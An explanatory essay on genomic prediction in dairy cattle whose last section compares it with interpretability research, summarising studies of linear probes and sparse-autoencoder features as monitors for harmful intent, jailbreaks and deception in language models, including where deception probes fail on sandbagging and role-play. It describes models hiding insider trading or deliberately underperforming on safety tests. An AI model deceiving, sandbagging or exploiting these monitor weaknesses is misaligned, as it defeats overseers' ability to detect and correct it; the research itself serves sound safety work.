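Even a small set of markers predicts partly by capturing family resemblance. Three hundred evenly spaced markers are too sparse to lie near most genes, but they still had some predictive power because they show which long stretches of chromosome a bull shares with his relatives. The best 300 markers also lost a larger share of the full set's accuracy for bulls whose sires were not in the reference population. For those bulls the correlation was 0.31, against 0.51 with all the markers, while for bulls with genotyped sires it was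 0.45 against 0.63. The first group had only 203 bulls, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

Moser, Khatkar and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of direct genomic values in Holstein bulls and cows*, ran a similar comparison in Australia. In their bulls, markers chosen for a particular trait gave much more accurate predictions than evenly spaced ones with 1,000 or fewer markers, but there was almost no difference with 5,000. Weller (2015), in *Predictive ability of selected subsets of single nucleotide polymorphisms*, wrote that in all published analyses, selected markers had predicted no more accurately than the full set, and often less accurately.

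The practical purpose of these studies was to design a chip cheap enough for ordinary cows. A chip of selected markers would have been awkward because each breed and trait needs a different selection. Evenly spaced markers turned out to be the better choice because of imputation, which fills in the markers missing from a cheap chip by comparing the animal with others that have the full set. In a test on Jersey bulls, Weigel and colleagues predicted milk yield from 2,942 evenly spaced markers with a correlation of 0.617. Imputation raised the correlation to 0.673, the same as with all 42,552 markers. With only 366 markers, imputation made too many mistakes and the correlation fell from 0.492 to 0.367.

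### Faster generations and faster gains

*Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that within a few years, most US inseminations used bulls that had only genomic evaluations. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect in the national Holstein database. The average age of bulls' sires when the bulls were born fell from about 7 years to under 2.5, and that of their dams fell from about 4 years to nearly 2.5.

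Yearly genetic gain rose by 50% to 100% for milk, fat and protein yield. It rose three- to fourfold for daughter pregnancy rate, productive life and somatic cell score, which have low heritability and had barely improved under the old system. Records from a bull's first 100 daughters give relatively little information about the fertility of his daughters in general, so breeders had found it much harder to select for fertility than for milk.

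The latest official figures come from April 2025, when the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the US evaluations, reset the zero point from which it measures all cows. It does this every five years by comparing cows born five years apart. CDCB's *Genetic Base Change Resources* (2025) gives the difference between cows born in 2015 and 2020, and the US Agricultural Research Service published the same comparison for cows born in 2000 and 2005, before genomic selection. Both sources report predicted transmitting ability, which is half the breeding value, so the figures in the table have been doubled and converted to yearly gains.

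| Yearly gain in breeding value, US Holstein cows | Born 2000 to 2005 | Born 2015 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 76 kg | 136 kg |
| Fat | 2.7 kg | 8.0 kg |
| Protein | 2.5 kg | 5.3 kg |
| Productive life | 0.24 months | 0.92 months |

The gain in milk is 80% higher and the gain in protein has doubled. The figures for 2015 to 2020 do not include the CDCB's adjustment for inbreeding. Cole's *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* also reports that protein gain almost doubled in Holstein bulls, but it puts the rise for fat at only about 50%, so the near-tripling of fat gain in the table may be partly due to the years compared. The actual gain in milk is well below the 336 kg of the simplified scheme, both because of the slower pathways and because breeders select for many traits at once. Over the years, the net merit index has put less weight on yield and more on health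 and fertility.

Other US breeds gained less. Yearly progress in milk yield rose only slightly in Jerseys, from 59 kg to 64 kg, and fell from 42 kg to 12 kg in Guernseys, a small breed. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that yearly gain in French bulls rose by 50% in Montbéliardes, 71% in Normandes and 33% in Holsteins.

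Faster selection also increased inbreeding. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that average inbreeding in genotyped North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016.

### How much each change contributed

At least four things changed at about the same time: breeders had a new statistical method, far more markers, a large reference population and much younger parents. No experiment has varied all four, but there is some evidence on each.

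VanRaden and colleagues varied the first three in the same set of bulls. They measured how much of the variance in the daughters' performance each prediction explained, without the adjustments that turn this share into a reliability. Averaged over the 27 traits, the parent average explained 19%, a model that shrank all marker effects equally explained 36%, and one that allowed for a few large effects explained 37%. The choice between these two models mattered little, except for fat content (55% against 63%) and protein content (51% against 58%). Keeping all the markers mattered much more, if Weigel's results for net merit are a guide.

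Marker density also mattered less than one might expect. The predictions kept about 80% of their advantage over parent average when they used only every fourth marker, or 9,604 in total. Holsteins share long stretches of DNA from a few popular bulls that lived four to ten generations earlier, so a few hundred markers per chromosome are enough to trace those stretches. A population with more distant common ancestors would need more markers.

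The number of bulls in the reference population made the largest difference. For net merit, markers added 4 percentage points to the share of variance explained with 1,151 bulls, 9 with 2,130, 13 with 2,609 and 17 with 3,576. The smaller figures are imprecise because the researchers checked them on only 250 to 500 younger bulls, but the gain rose steeply and had not levelled off. Without the stored semen, the first genomic evaluations would have been little better than evaluations based on pedigree.

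Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit*, give figures that can be used to roughly separate the effect of better selection from that of shorter generations. For each of the four kinds of parent, they measured the generation interval and the selection differential, which is the amount by which the chosen parents' estimated breeding values exceeded the average. The table adds up each measure across the four kinds of parent and divides the total selection differential by the total generation interval.

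| Breed | Births in | Sum of differentials | Sum of intervals | Yearly gain in net merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | 2006–2010 | $845 | 21.0 years | $40 |
| Holstein | 2011–2016 | $1,290 | 14.9 years | $87 |
| Jersey | 2006–2010 | $691 | 21.5 years | $32 |
| Jersey | 2011–2016 | $925 | 15.9 years | $58 |
| Brown Swiss | 2006–2010 | $584 | 25.2 years | $23 |
| Brown Swiss | 2011–2016 | $609 | 21.6 years | $28 |

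In Holsteins, yearly genetic gain rose by a factor of 2.15. Shorter generation intervals contributed a factor of 1.41 and larger selection differentials a factor of 1.53, or about half of the increase each. Genomic prediction probably caused only part of the growth in differentials, which had already increased by almost half between the first and second halves of the 2000s. Brown Swiss breeders, who had a smaller reference population and kept using older bulls, gained little from either change.

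The balance differs for other traits and countries. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that selection differentials for yields stayed fairly stable, so younger parents must explain most of the extra gain in milk. Fertility improved too much for younger parents to be the main reason. In French Holsteins the generation interval halved but yearly gain rose by only a third, which implies that gain per generation fell by about a third. Schaeffer had expected gain per generation to fall as intervals shortened, but by less.

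Without markers, breeders could not have sustained most of the benefit simply by using younger bulls. In the simplified scheme, a parent average with a reliability of 0.27 has an accuracy of 0.52, which with an interval of 2.5 years gives about 250 kg a year, compared with 154 kg from progeny testing. But a parent average is only that reliable when the parents have good evaluations of their own. If both parents were also chosen young, each with a reliability of 0.27, their calf's parent average would have a reliability of about 0.14, and the gain would fall to roughly 176 kg a year. Another generation without new information would reduce it to about 125 kg. Breeders also could not choose among full brothers, so selection would be weaker than the scheme assumes.

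Markers made early selection sustainable and were much more valuable when used for it. In simulations that Pryce and Daetwyler reviewed, companies that used genomic prediction only to decide which bulls to progeny test gained 12% to 16% more per year than with ordinary progeny testing. Companies that bred from the young bulls directly gained 28% to 108% more. The French marker programme had been limited to choosing bulls for progeny testing.

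Using young parents also makes the reference population go out of date faster, because each new generation is less closely related to the bulls with old records. Breeders therefore still need new records, which now come largely from cows. By 2025 the US database held 9.5 million genotypes from females and 0.7 million from males. Cole writes that the number of females surprised many in the field, who had expected companies to genotype only their bulls and perhaps a few elite cows.

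## Whether known causal variants improve genome-wide prediction

Genomic predictions lose accuracy as animals become less closely related to the reference population. A predictor based only on causal variants would work equally well in any cattle that carried them, provided the variants had the same effects everywhere, so this loss suggests that genomic predictions depend partly on something other than causal variants. Researchers have therefore tried to improve the predictions by adding information about where the causal variants probably lie.

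### Markers that only identify the family

Markers can predict milk yield even if none of them is near a gene that affects it. Suppose a bull with excellent daughters carries a rare allele on a chromosome with no effect on milk. Cows with this allele are often his descendants, and they give more milk than average because they also inherited his genes on other chromosomes. The analysis therefore assigns the allele a positive effect. This effect improves predictions for the bull's descendants as a group, but it cannot show which of his sons inherited his better genes.

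Habier, Fernando and Garrick (2013), in *Genomic BLUP Decoded*, distinguish three kinds of information that GBLUP uses. The first is family relationship, as in this example. The second is cosegregation, the linkage within families that the French marker programme relied on. The third is linkage disequilibrium that already existed among the pedigree's founders.

They measured the contributions in simulated dairy cattle, with 1,001 recorded animals and a heritability of 0.5. Each young animal had seven half-siblings with records. When they put all the QTL on chromosomes without markers, so that the markers captured only family relationships, accuracy was 0.22. An ordinary pedigree would have given about 0.35. Linkage disequilibrium alone, in animals without recorded relatives, gave 0.47, and all three contributions together gave 0.56. As the reference population grew from 98 to 1,995 recorded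 animals, the accuracy added by recorded relatives fell from 0.21 to 0.05.

Family information also goes out of date sooner. In a 2007 simulation (*The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*), Habier, Fernando and Dekkers predicted breeding values for the offspring of 1,000 recorded animals. The accuracy was 0.70 in total and 0.55 from linkage disequilibrium alone. The part due to linkage disequilibrium was fairly persistent over later generations, whereas an animal's relationship to the recorded animals halves with each generation.

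### Bulls with and without close relatives

The same German study looked for this pattern in 3,863 real Holstein bulls. The researchers repeatedly chose about 2,096 bulls as a reference population for estimating marker effects and a smaller group for testing the predictions, and they varied how closely the two groups were related. In the easier tests, the test bulls had an average of 10 half-brothers in the reference population. In the hardest, all their relatives there were more distant than a half-brother's son.

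Accuracy fell for all four traits as the close relatives dropped out. The researchers used the size of the fall to estimate how accurate predictions based on linkage disequilibrium alone would be.

| Trait | Best accuracy with close relatives | Linkage disequilibrium alone, BayesB | Linkage disequilibrium alone, GBLUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Fat yield | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
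| Protein yield | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Somatic cell count | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

These estimates are rough because each comes from a regression on only four levels of relatedness, and the hardest test included just 176 bulls. They still suggest that BayesB used linkage disequilibrium better than GBLUP did, although the two methods differed much less in overall accuracy.

Testing on close relatives can also hide the effect of having too few records. When the researchers halved the reference population but kept the test bulls' fathers and brothers in it, overall accuracy for the three yields fell by only 0.03 to 0.05. For milk yield, however, BayesB's accuracy due to linkage disequilibrium fell from 0.41 to 0.24.

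The German group worried that this would discourage faster breeding. If a company bred from a proven bull's sons at 18 months, the grandsons would be ready for selection about two and a half years later, before their fathers had daughters with records. The group thought breeders would probably reject the resulting low accuracies and keep the long generation interval. In the United States, however, breeders shortened the interval.

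### From Holsteins to Jerseys

Prediction across breeds is a harder test because it can use hardly any family relationships. Hayes, Bowman and colleagues (2009), in *Accuracy of genomic breeding values in multi-breed dairy cattle populations*, estimated the effects of 39,048 markers in 781 Holstein bulls, in 287 Jersey bulls, and in both breeds together. The table shows how well each set of effects predicted the breeding values of 77 younger Jersey bulls.

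| Reference population and method | Milk yield | Fat yield | Protein yield | Fat content | Protein content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holsteins, GBLUP | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Holsteins, BayesA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Jerseys, GBLUP | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Jerseys, BayesA | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Both breeds, BayesA | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

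GBLUP trained on Holsteins failed to predict any trait in Jerseys except fat content. BayesA did much better, perhaps because it concentrates effects on fewer markers, which are more likely to be near the QTL. With only 77 bulls, though, a method with no predictive ability would often give a correlation as far from zero as 0.2, so the smaller BayesA figures are weak evidence. Neither method worked in the other direction, possibly because there were so few Jerseys to train on. Marker effects estimated in Jerseys predicted Holstein fat content with an accuracy of at most 0.17 and the other traits with an accuracy of about zero.

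Fat content was the exception because *DGAT1* varies in both breeds. When Hayes and colleagues analysed Holsteins alone, BayesA assigned part of the gene's effect to a marker about 200,000 base pairs away. When they analysed both breeds together, that marker lost its effect and the one right beside the gene kept it. A distant marker may accompany the causal variant in one breed but not in another, so a mixed reference population tends to favour close markers.

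The chip's markers were about 65,000 base pairs apart, but earlier work had suggested that associations would hold in both Holsteins and Jerseys only at distances of 10,000 base pairs or less. Denser markers alone did not make prediction across breeds accurate. In *Impact of QTL properties on the accuracy of multi-breed genomic prediction*, predictions from one breed to the other had accuracies between 0.01 and 0.19. Adding 2,000 animals of the other breed to a reference population did not significantly improve predictions at any marker density.

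### When large loci deserve extra weight

BayesA's advantage should depend on how concentrated a trait's genetic effects are. Hayes, Pryce and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Architecture of Complex Traits and Accuracy of Genomic Prediction*, tested this with three traits in Australian Holsteins. They scored how much of each bull's coat was black, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The other two traits, milk fat content and overall type (a combined score for a cow's build), came from data on the bulls' daughters.

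| | Share of coat that is black | Fat content | Overall type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulls in the reference population | 327 | 756 | 756 |
| Accuracy of GBLUP | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of BayesA | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

A few loci have large effects on coat colour. Markers in or near *KIT* and *MITF*, two genes that affect white spotting in other mammals, and a third locus on chromosome 8 together explained 24% of the variation. Fat content is influenced by *DGAT1* and many loci with small effects. For overall type, the researchers found only small effects, and allowing for large effects in the prediction model slightly reduced its accuracy.

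Fewer than 10 markers predicted coat colour almost as well as the full set. A rough calculation shows why. The heritability of a bull's coat score was 0.74, so loci that explain 24% of the variation in scores explain about 32% of the genetic variance. Knowing their effects exactly would give an accuracy of √0.32, or 0.57, close to the 0.59 from all the markers. Chromosome segments that each explained less than 0.1% of the genetic variance seemed to account for about half of it in total, but with 327 bulls, Hayes and colleagues could not estimate such small effects well enough to improve the prediction. For overall type, they needed 2,000 markers to get more than 90% of the full set's accuracy.

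A short list of loci can therefore predict nearly as well as the whole genome when some effects are large and records are scarce. Breeders do not have to know the genes to benefit, because BayesA estimated the large effects from the records alone.

Later studies used BayesR, which assumes that each marker's effect is either zero or comes from one of three normal distributions, with small, medium or large variance. In *Improved precision of QTL mapping using a nonlinear Bayesian method*, BayesR raised average accuracy for five milk traits in Holsteins from 0.66 with GBLUP to 0.69. Most of the improvement came from fat content, for which accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.81. *A hybrid expectation maximisation and MCMC sampling algorithm* reports a larger improvement for fat content in Jerseys, from 0.54 to 0.71, but none for fertility in either breed.

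### Adding a list of likely genes

Before it uses the records, BayesR treats every variant as equally likely to affect the trait. MacLeod, Bowman and colleagues (2016) changed this with BayesRC, which they described in *Exploiting biological priors and sequence variants enhances QTL discovery and genomic prediction*. The analyst sorts the variants into classes, such as those in genes with a known role in milk production and all the rest. BayesRC estimates from the records what proportion of each class has small, medium or large effects. It is more likely to assign an effect to a variant in a class with many real effects. If the classes are uninformative, BayesRC estimates similar proportions for all of them, and its results differ little from those of BayesR.

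The first test of BayesRC used real cattle genotypes and simulated traits, each with 4,000 causal variants. In one simulation, all of these variants lay in or near 790 genes, and the analyst knew which genes. The reference population contained Holsteins and Jerseys. BayesRC was 16% more accurate than BayesR in a third breed, Australian Reds, and the gain was smaller in animals more closely related to the reference population. Accuracy in Australian Reds still improved by 9% when a third of the causal variants were wrongly put in the class for all other variants, and by 6% when half were.

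In another simulation, a less precise classification of variants did not improve accuracy. All the causal variants either changed a protein or lay elsewhere in or near genes, and the analyst sorted variants into these two classes. Only 3% of the variants in the first class and 0.5% in the second were causal.

MacLeod and colleagues based the test on real milk records on 790 genes whose activity had changed in experiments that altered milk yield. The reference population was 16,214 Australian Holsteins and Jerseys. The table gives accuracies for 869 Red Holstein bulls and 655 Australian Red cows, and includes a check in which random genes replaced the milk genes.

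| Variants and method | Red Holstein: milk | Fat | Protein | Australian Red: milk | Fat | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,641 chip markers, BayesR | 0.580 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.155 |
| 994,019 chip and sequence variants, BayesR | 0.601 | 0.543 | 0.548 | 0.258 | 0.275 | 0.174 |
| Same variants, BayesRC with milk genes | 0.604 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.154 |
| Same variants, BayesRC with random genes | 0.602 | 0.541 | 0.551 | 0.253 | 0.272 | 0.180 |

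Adding sequence variants from in and around genes raised accuracy by 0.01 to 0.02. The list of milk genes made almost no difference in Red Holsteins. It helped most with milk yield in Australian Reds, where it raised accuracy by 0.020, or by 0.017 with a second, partly overlapping reference population. This fits the simulation, because milk yield is the trait the list was meant for and Australian Reds are the more distant breed. But accuracy for protein fell by 0.020 in the same cows, and their records are noisier than those of progeny-tested bulls.

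The researchers call the gain in real cattle "only modest at best". The listed genes and the regions around them contained about 7% of the variants and explained about 19% of the genetic variance in milk yield, nearly three times their share. The rest of the genome accounted for the other 81% or so.

### How good the lists are

A perfect list of causal variants would improve prediction more, but cattle records cannot easily confirm that a list is right. *BayesR3 enables fast MCMC blocked processing for largescale multi-trait genomic prediction* reports a test on a simulated trait, with all 4,000 causal variants in one class and 396,000 irrelevant markers in another. The method estimated that about 20% of the causal variants (some 800) and 1% of the irrelevant markers (about 4,000) affected the trait. These errors arose mainly from linkage disequilibrium between the classes, because a marker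 that nearly always accompanies a causal variant predicts almost as well. Prediction accuracy still improved, by an amount that depended on the breed and the heritability.

Real causal variants are harder to identify because the variant with the strongest association in a region is often not the causal one, as *Integrative analysis of GWAS, Bayesian fine-mapping, Mendelian randomization and colocalization* notes. MacLeod and colleagues found strong evidence for a variant in *PAEP*, the gene for a milk whey protein. In their cattle, this variant always occurred with 61 others just upstream of the gene, so any of these variants could have been the cause.

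The list of causal variants may also be very long. Xiang, MacLeod and colleagues (2021), in *Genome-wide fine-mapping identifies pleiotropic and functional variants that predict many traits*, studied 17 million variants and 34 traits in more than 44,000 Australian dairy cattle. They estimated an average of one QTL affecting several traits in every 50,000 base pairs. In a genome of about 2.7 billion base pairs, that would be about 54,000 QTL, roughly the number of markers on the standard chip. They used evidence on function, evolution and effects on multiple traits to select about 80,000 variants, which predicted many traits in cattle populations around the world.

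Using every sequence variant avoids the need for a list of causal variants, but the results have been disappointing. *Opportunities and computational challenges in large-scale whole-genome sequencing data analysis* finds limited evidence that sequence data improve on ordinary chips, particularly in cattle, whose genomes share long segments. Evaluation centres also need a manageable number of variants. In *Selecting sequence variants to improve genomic predictions for dairy cattle*, VanRaden, Tooker and colleagues (2017) had data on 26,970 Holstein bulls, with 481,904 candidate SNPs from sequencing to choose from in addition to 312,614 chip markers.

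Adding selected sequence variants to a standard chip has worked better. *Sharing of either phenotypes or genetic variants can increase the accuracy* cites evidence from cattle and sheep that several thousand highly predictive variants can improve accuracy, and describes them as particularly useful for animals with few relatives in the reference population.

That advantage does not always appear. *Functionally prioritised whole-genome sequence variants improve the accuracy of genomic prediction* tested BayesRC on heat tolerance, measured by how milk, fat and protein yields change in hot conditions. The researchers chose the priority variants using Holstein cows and estimated the effects in Holstein and Jersey bulls. Averaged over the three measures, BayesRC was more accurate than BayesR by 0.03 in Holsteins and 0.06 in crossbred cows, but less accurate by about 0.02 in Jerseys. Jerseys should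 also have gained if the chosen variants had been causal in both breeds, so many of the variants were probably just good markers for Holsteins.

### More records or better biology

Within one breed, knowing the causal variants adds little because nearby variants tend to be inherited together, and breeders can predict yield from their combined effect. Suppose a Holstein's genome behaves like 2,000 independent segments and 4,000 variants affect milk yield, so that each segment contains two on average. In one segment, a variant that adds 30 kg of milk nearly always occurs with another that subtracts 10 kg. Breeders can learn from records that the segment adds 20 kg, and they gain almost nothing by separating the two effects. With enough records, they can estimate every segment well without identifying any variant. Biological knowledge is more useful when records are scarce and a few loci have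 large effects, as with coat colour.

In another breed, the variant that adds 30 kg may occur without the one that subtracts 10 kg, or the same markers may occur without either variant. The estimate of 20 kg is then wrong, but separate estimates for the two variants could still be right. This is a good reason to think that causal knowledge matters most when the target population differs from the reference population, and the BayesRC simulations support it. The evidence from real cattle is much weaker, except for fat content, where one gene with a large effect varies in both breeds. The improvement for milk in Australian Reds was small, and the Jerseys in the heat-tolerance study did not benefit. Better lists of causal variants might change this, because both studies used variants that were only likely to be causal.

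For now, records from the target breed usually help more. Records from the 287 Jersey bulls predicted all five milk traits in young Jerseys better than records from the 781 Holsteins did, whichever method the researchers used. Causal variants would help most where breeders cannot easily collect such records, for example for feed efficiency in a small breed, which requires recording how much each cow eats.

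## Detecting properties of language models from a few features or from whole activations

Breeders cannot see how much milk a bull calf's daughters will give, so they predict it from thousands of markers. Knowing a few of the causal variants has rarely improved these predictions much. Researchers who monitor language models also have to predict things they cannot see directly, such as whether a user intends harm or an answer is deceptive. They can read thousands of numbers inside the model while it processes the text, and build a detector either from all of them or from a few features whose meaning they think they know.

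### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. An activation also reflects the text before the token, so the activation of the last token can carry information about a whole prompt.

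A linear probe turns an activation into a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, stresses that evidence from probes is correlational. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the model may not use that information.

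A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on a language model's activations, without any labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain how it works. An encoder converts each activation into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value, to rebuild the activation. Training makes this total as small as possible:

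squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × sum of the feature values

The second term forces most values to zero, so the SAE has to describe each activation with a few features. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest values. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect texts in which its value is high and ask a language model what they have in common. Peng and colleagues list features for climate change, the Byzantine Empire and two-digit numbers. The original numbers in an activation are much harder to interpret individually, because each usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

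### The same equation in cattle and language models

Interpretability researchers do not seem to have compared their detectors with livestock breeding, but most of the parts have a counterpart.

| Livestock | Language model |
|---|---|
| Animal | Text |
| Marker | One number in the activation |
| Trait record | Label |
| Reference population | Labelled examples |
| Estimated marker effect | Probe weight |
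| Predicted breeding value | Probe score |
| A few mapped loci | A few named SAE features |
| Another breed | Texts unlike the labelled examples |

The match is closest for a probe with a ridge penalty. Suppose people rate texts for hostility. Let H be the table of activations, with a row for each text and a column for each number, after subtracting each column's average. If y is the list of ratings and ȳ is their average, the weights are

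w = (H′H + λI)⁻¹ H′(y − ȳ)

This is the equation for marker effects in ridge genomic prediction, with H in place of X and w in place of ĝ. The earlier example of three cows and a calf also works for four texts. If the animals' genotypes were the texts' activations and the first three texts were rated +4.0, +2.4 and −2.4, the weights would be 0.8, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.2. The fourth text would score +1.0, which corresponds to the calf's predicted +100 kg.

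The penalty is necessary for the same reason as in cattle, since a probe with 3,584 weights may have only 1,000 labelled texts. Breeders can calculate λ from the heritability, whereas researchers who build probes usually try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out examples. Most probe labels are yes or no, so researchers use logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability. Logistic regression has no simple formula for the weights, but the usual version also penalises the sum of their squares.

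A ridge probe is also equivalent to GBLUP, in that its score for a new text depends only on how closely the text's activation resembles those of the labelled texts, much as a calf's prediction depends on its genomic relationships. A probe can therefore do well by detecting the kind of text rather than the property of interest, just as a marker can predict well by only identifying a bull's family.

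### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder features with whole activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. For each text, they took the activation of the last token in Gemma 2 9B. They fitted five kinds of detector to whole activations, including logistic regression with a ridge penalty. For the feature-based detectors, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, much as marker-assisted selection picked loci with significant effects. They then fitted a logistic regression to those features alone.

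Each detector's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to get the order backwards.

The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods would improve results, using whichever method did best on validation examples for each task. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was the best choice for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC on new examples.

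A short list of meaningful features should be most useful when the data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a whole-activation probe that also used every token. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for SAEs disappeared each time the group found a stronger method to compare them with.

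They also tested eight tasks on altered examples, such as translated texts or texts with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Logistic regression on whole activations usually performed better. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it represented the English phrase and not the idea.

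### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test of detectors on unfamiliar texts. The detectors were meant to identify harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The researchers also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking for the word count of a harmful-looking text.

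The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and disguises. The team expected whole-activation probes to do better on familiar prompts and SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The whole-activation probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes using a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes using about 20 features fit them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

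One cause was that the SAE had discarded useful information. When the team fitted a probe to the activations rebuilt from all its features, AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss, just as testing genomic predictions only on close relatives can hide how poorly they work in other animals.

Harmful intent may be like a polygenic trait, with contributions from many concepts, but the experiment cannot show this. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, so it normally involves most of the 3,584 numbers. Even if harmful intent were a single direction, a probe would need weights on most of the numbers to read it, and an SAE that had failed to learn that direction would do badly. The DeepMind team considered both explanations and guessed that several problems contributed.

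The loss from using few features was also much smaller than the loss from using few markers in cattle. In Weigel's study of net merit, the best 300 markers explained about half as much of the variation as all 32,518. In the DeepMind study, using five or more features generally worked almost as well as the whole-activation probe. This difference is not very surprising, because SAE training is designed to put each concept into as few features as possible, while nothing concentrates the genes for milk yield near a few markers.

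Later comparisons are mixed. In a model that physicists use to study neutrinos, a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for that task (*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026)). AxBench, a benchmark known mainly for its steering results, also found that simple methods detect concepts better than SAEs. But in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), probes for deception and sycophancy worked better on new datasets when they used only a few directions instead of whole activations. These were the main directions in which a model's activations varied as it played different roles. Using fewer dimensions can evidently help if researchers choose them with the property in mind.

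### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to detect than harmful intent because researchers first need examples of it. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues created examples by giving a model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to be honest and once after telling it to be deceptive. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true.

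According to the summary in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a deception probe trained on simple facts still reached AUCs above 0.96 in scenarios where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. It also gave high deception scores to some completely honest answers, and follow-up work found that such probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deception.

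Natarajan and colleagues then tested the same method on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model than the one in the original study. The average AUC was 0.689. It was 0.984 for a game that required the model to lie convincingly, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 for questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to answer falsely when they can answer correctly.

They trained 2,000 probes to find out what caused these differences. The wording of the paired instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and the choice of layer 2.7%. The best single probe had an average AUC of 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset would have given 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they used the test results to pick. When they instead trained a probe on examples from the same dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993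 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information, but it was hard to find weights that worked for more than one kind of deception. Breeders had the same problem with marker effects that worked in Holsteins but failed in Jerseys.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many deception probes rely on patterns that merely accompany lying in their training data, like genetic markers that only identify a family. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. True and false answers were easy to tell apart at first, because every false answer followed an instruction to play a character. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character instruction, so the instruction no longer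 indicated which was false.

In a further test, the prompt specified an answer format, such as square brackets, which the wrong answer followed and the correct answer did not. A probe that detects truth should score the correct answer higher, while one that detects obedience to instructions should score the wrong answer higher. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Probe | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character instruction | Correct answer breaks the format |
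|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, paired instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cundy and Gleave, 129,776 responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes had apparently learned to detect obedience along with truth, because the honest answers in their training data were usually also obedient. More examples of the same kind would not have helped. The probe with the largest training set in the study, 129,776 responses, had the worst result on the format test.

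Von Klinski and colleagues corrected this by adding examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. Their probe was still a logistic regression on whole activations. Its perfect score on the format test is unsurprising because they designed the training data with that problem in mind. Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence because the training data contained no characters. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an even larger effect of training data. Truth probes trained only on texts where the model honestly followed its instructions scored near zero when it answered falsely, while probes trained on both honest and deceptive texts scored 1.000.

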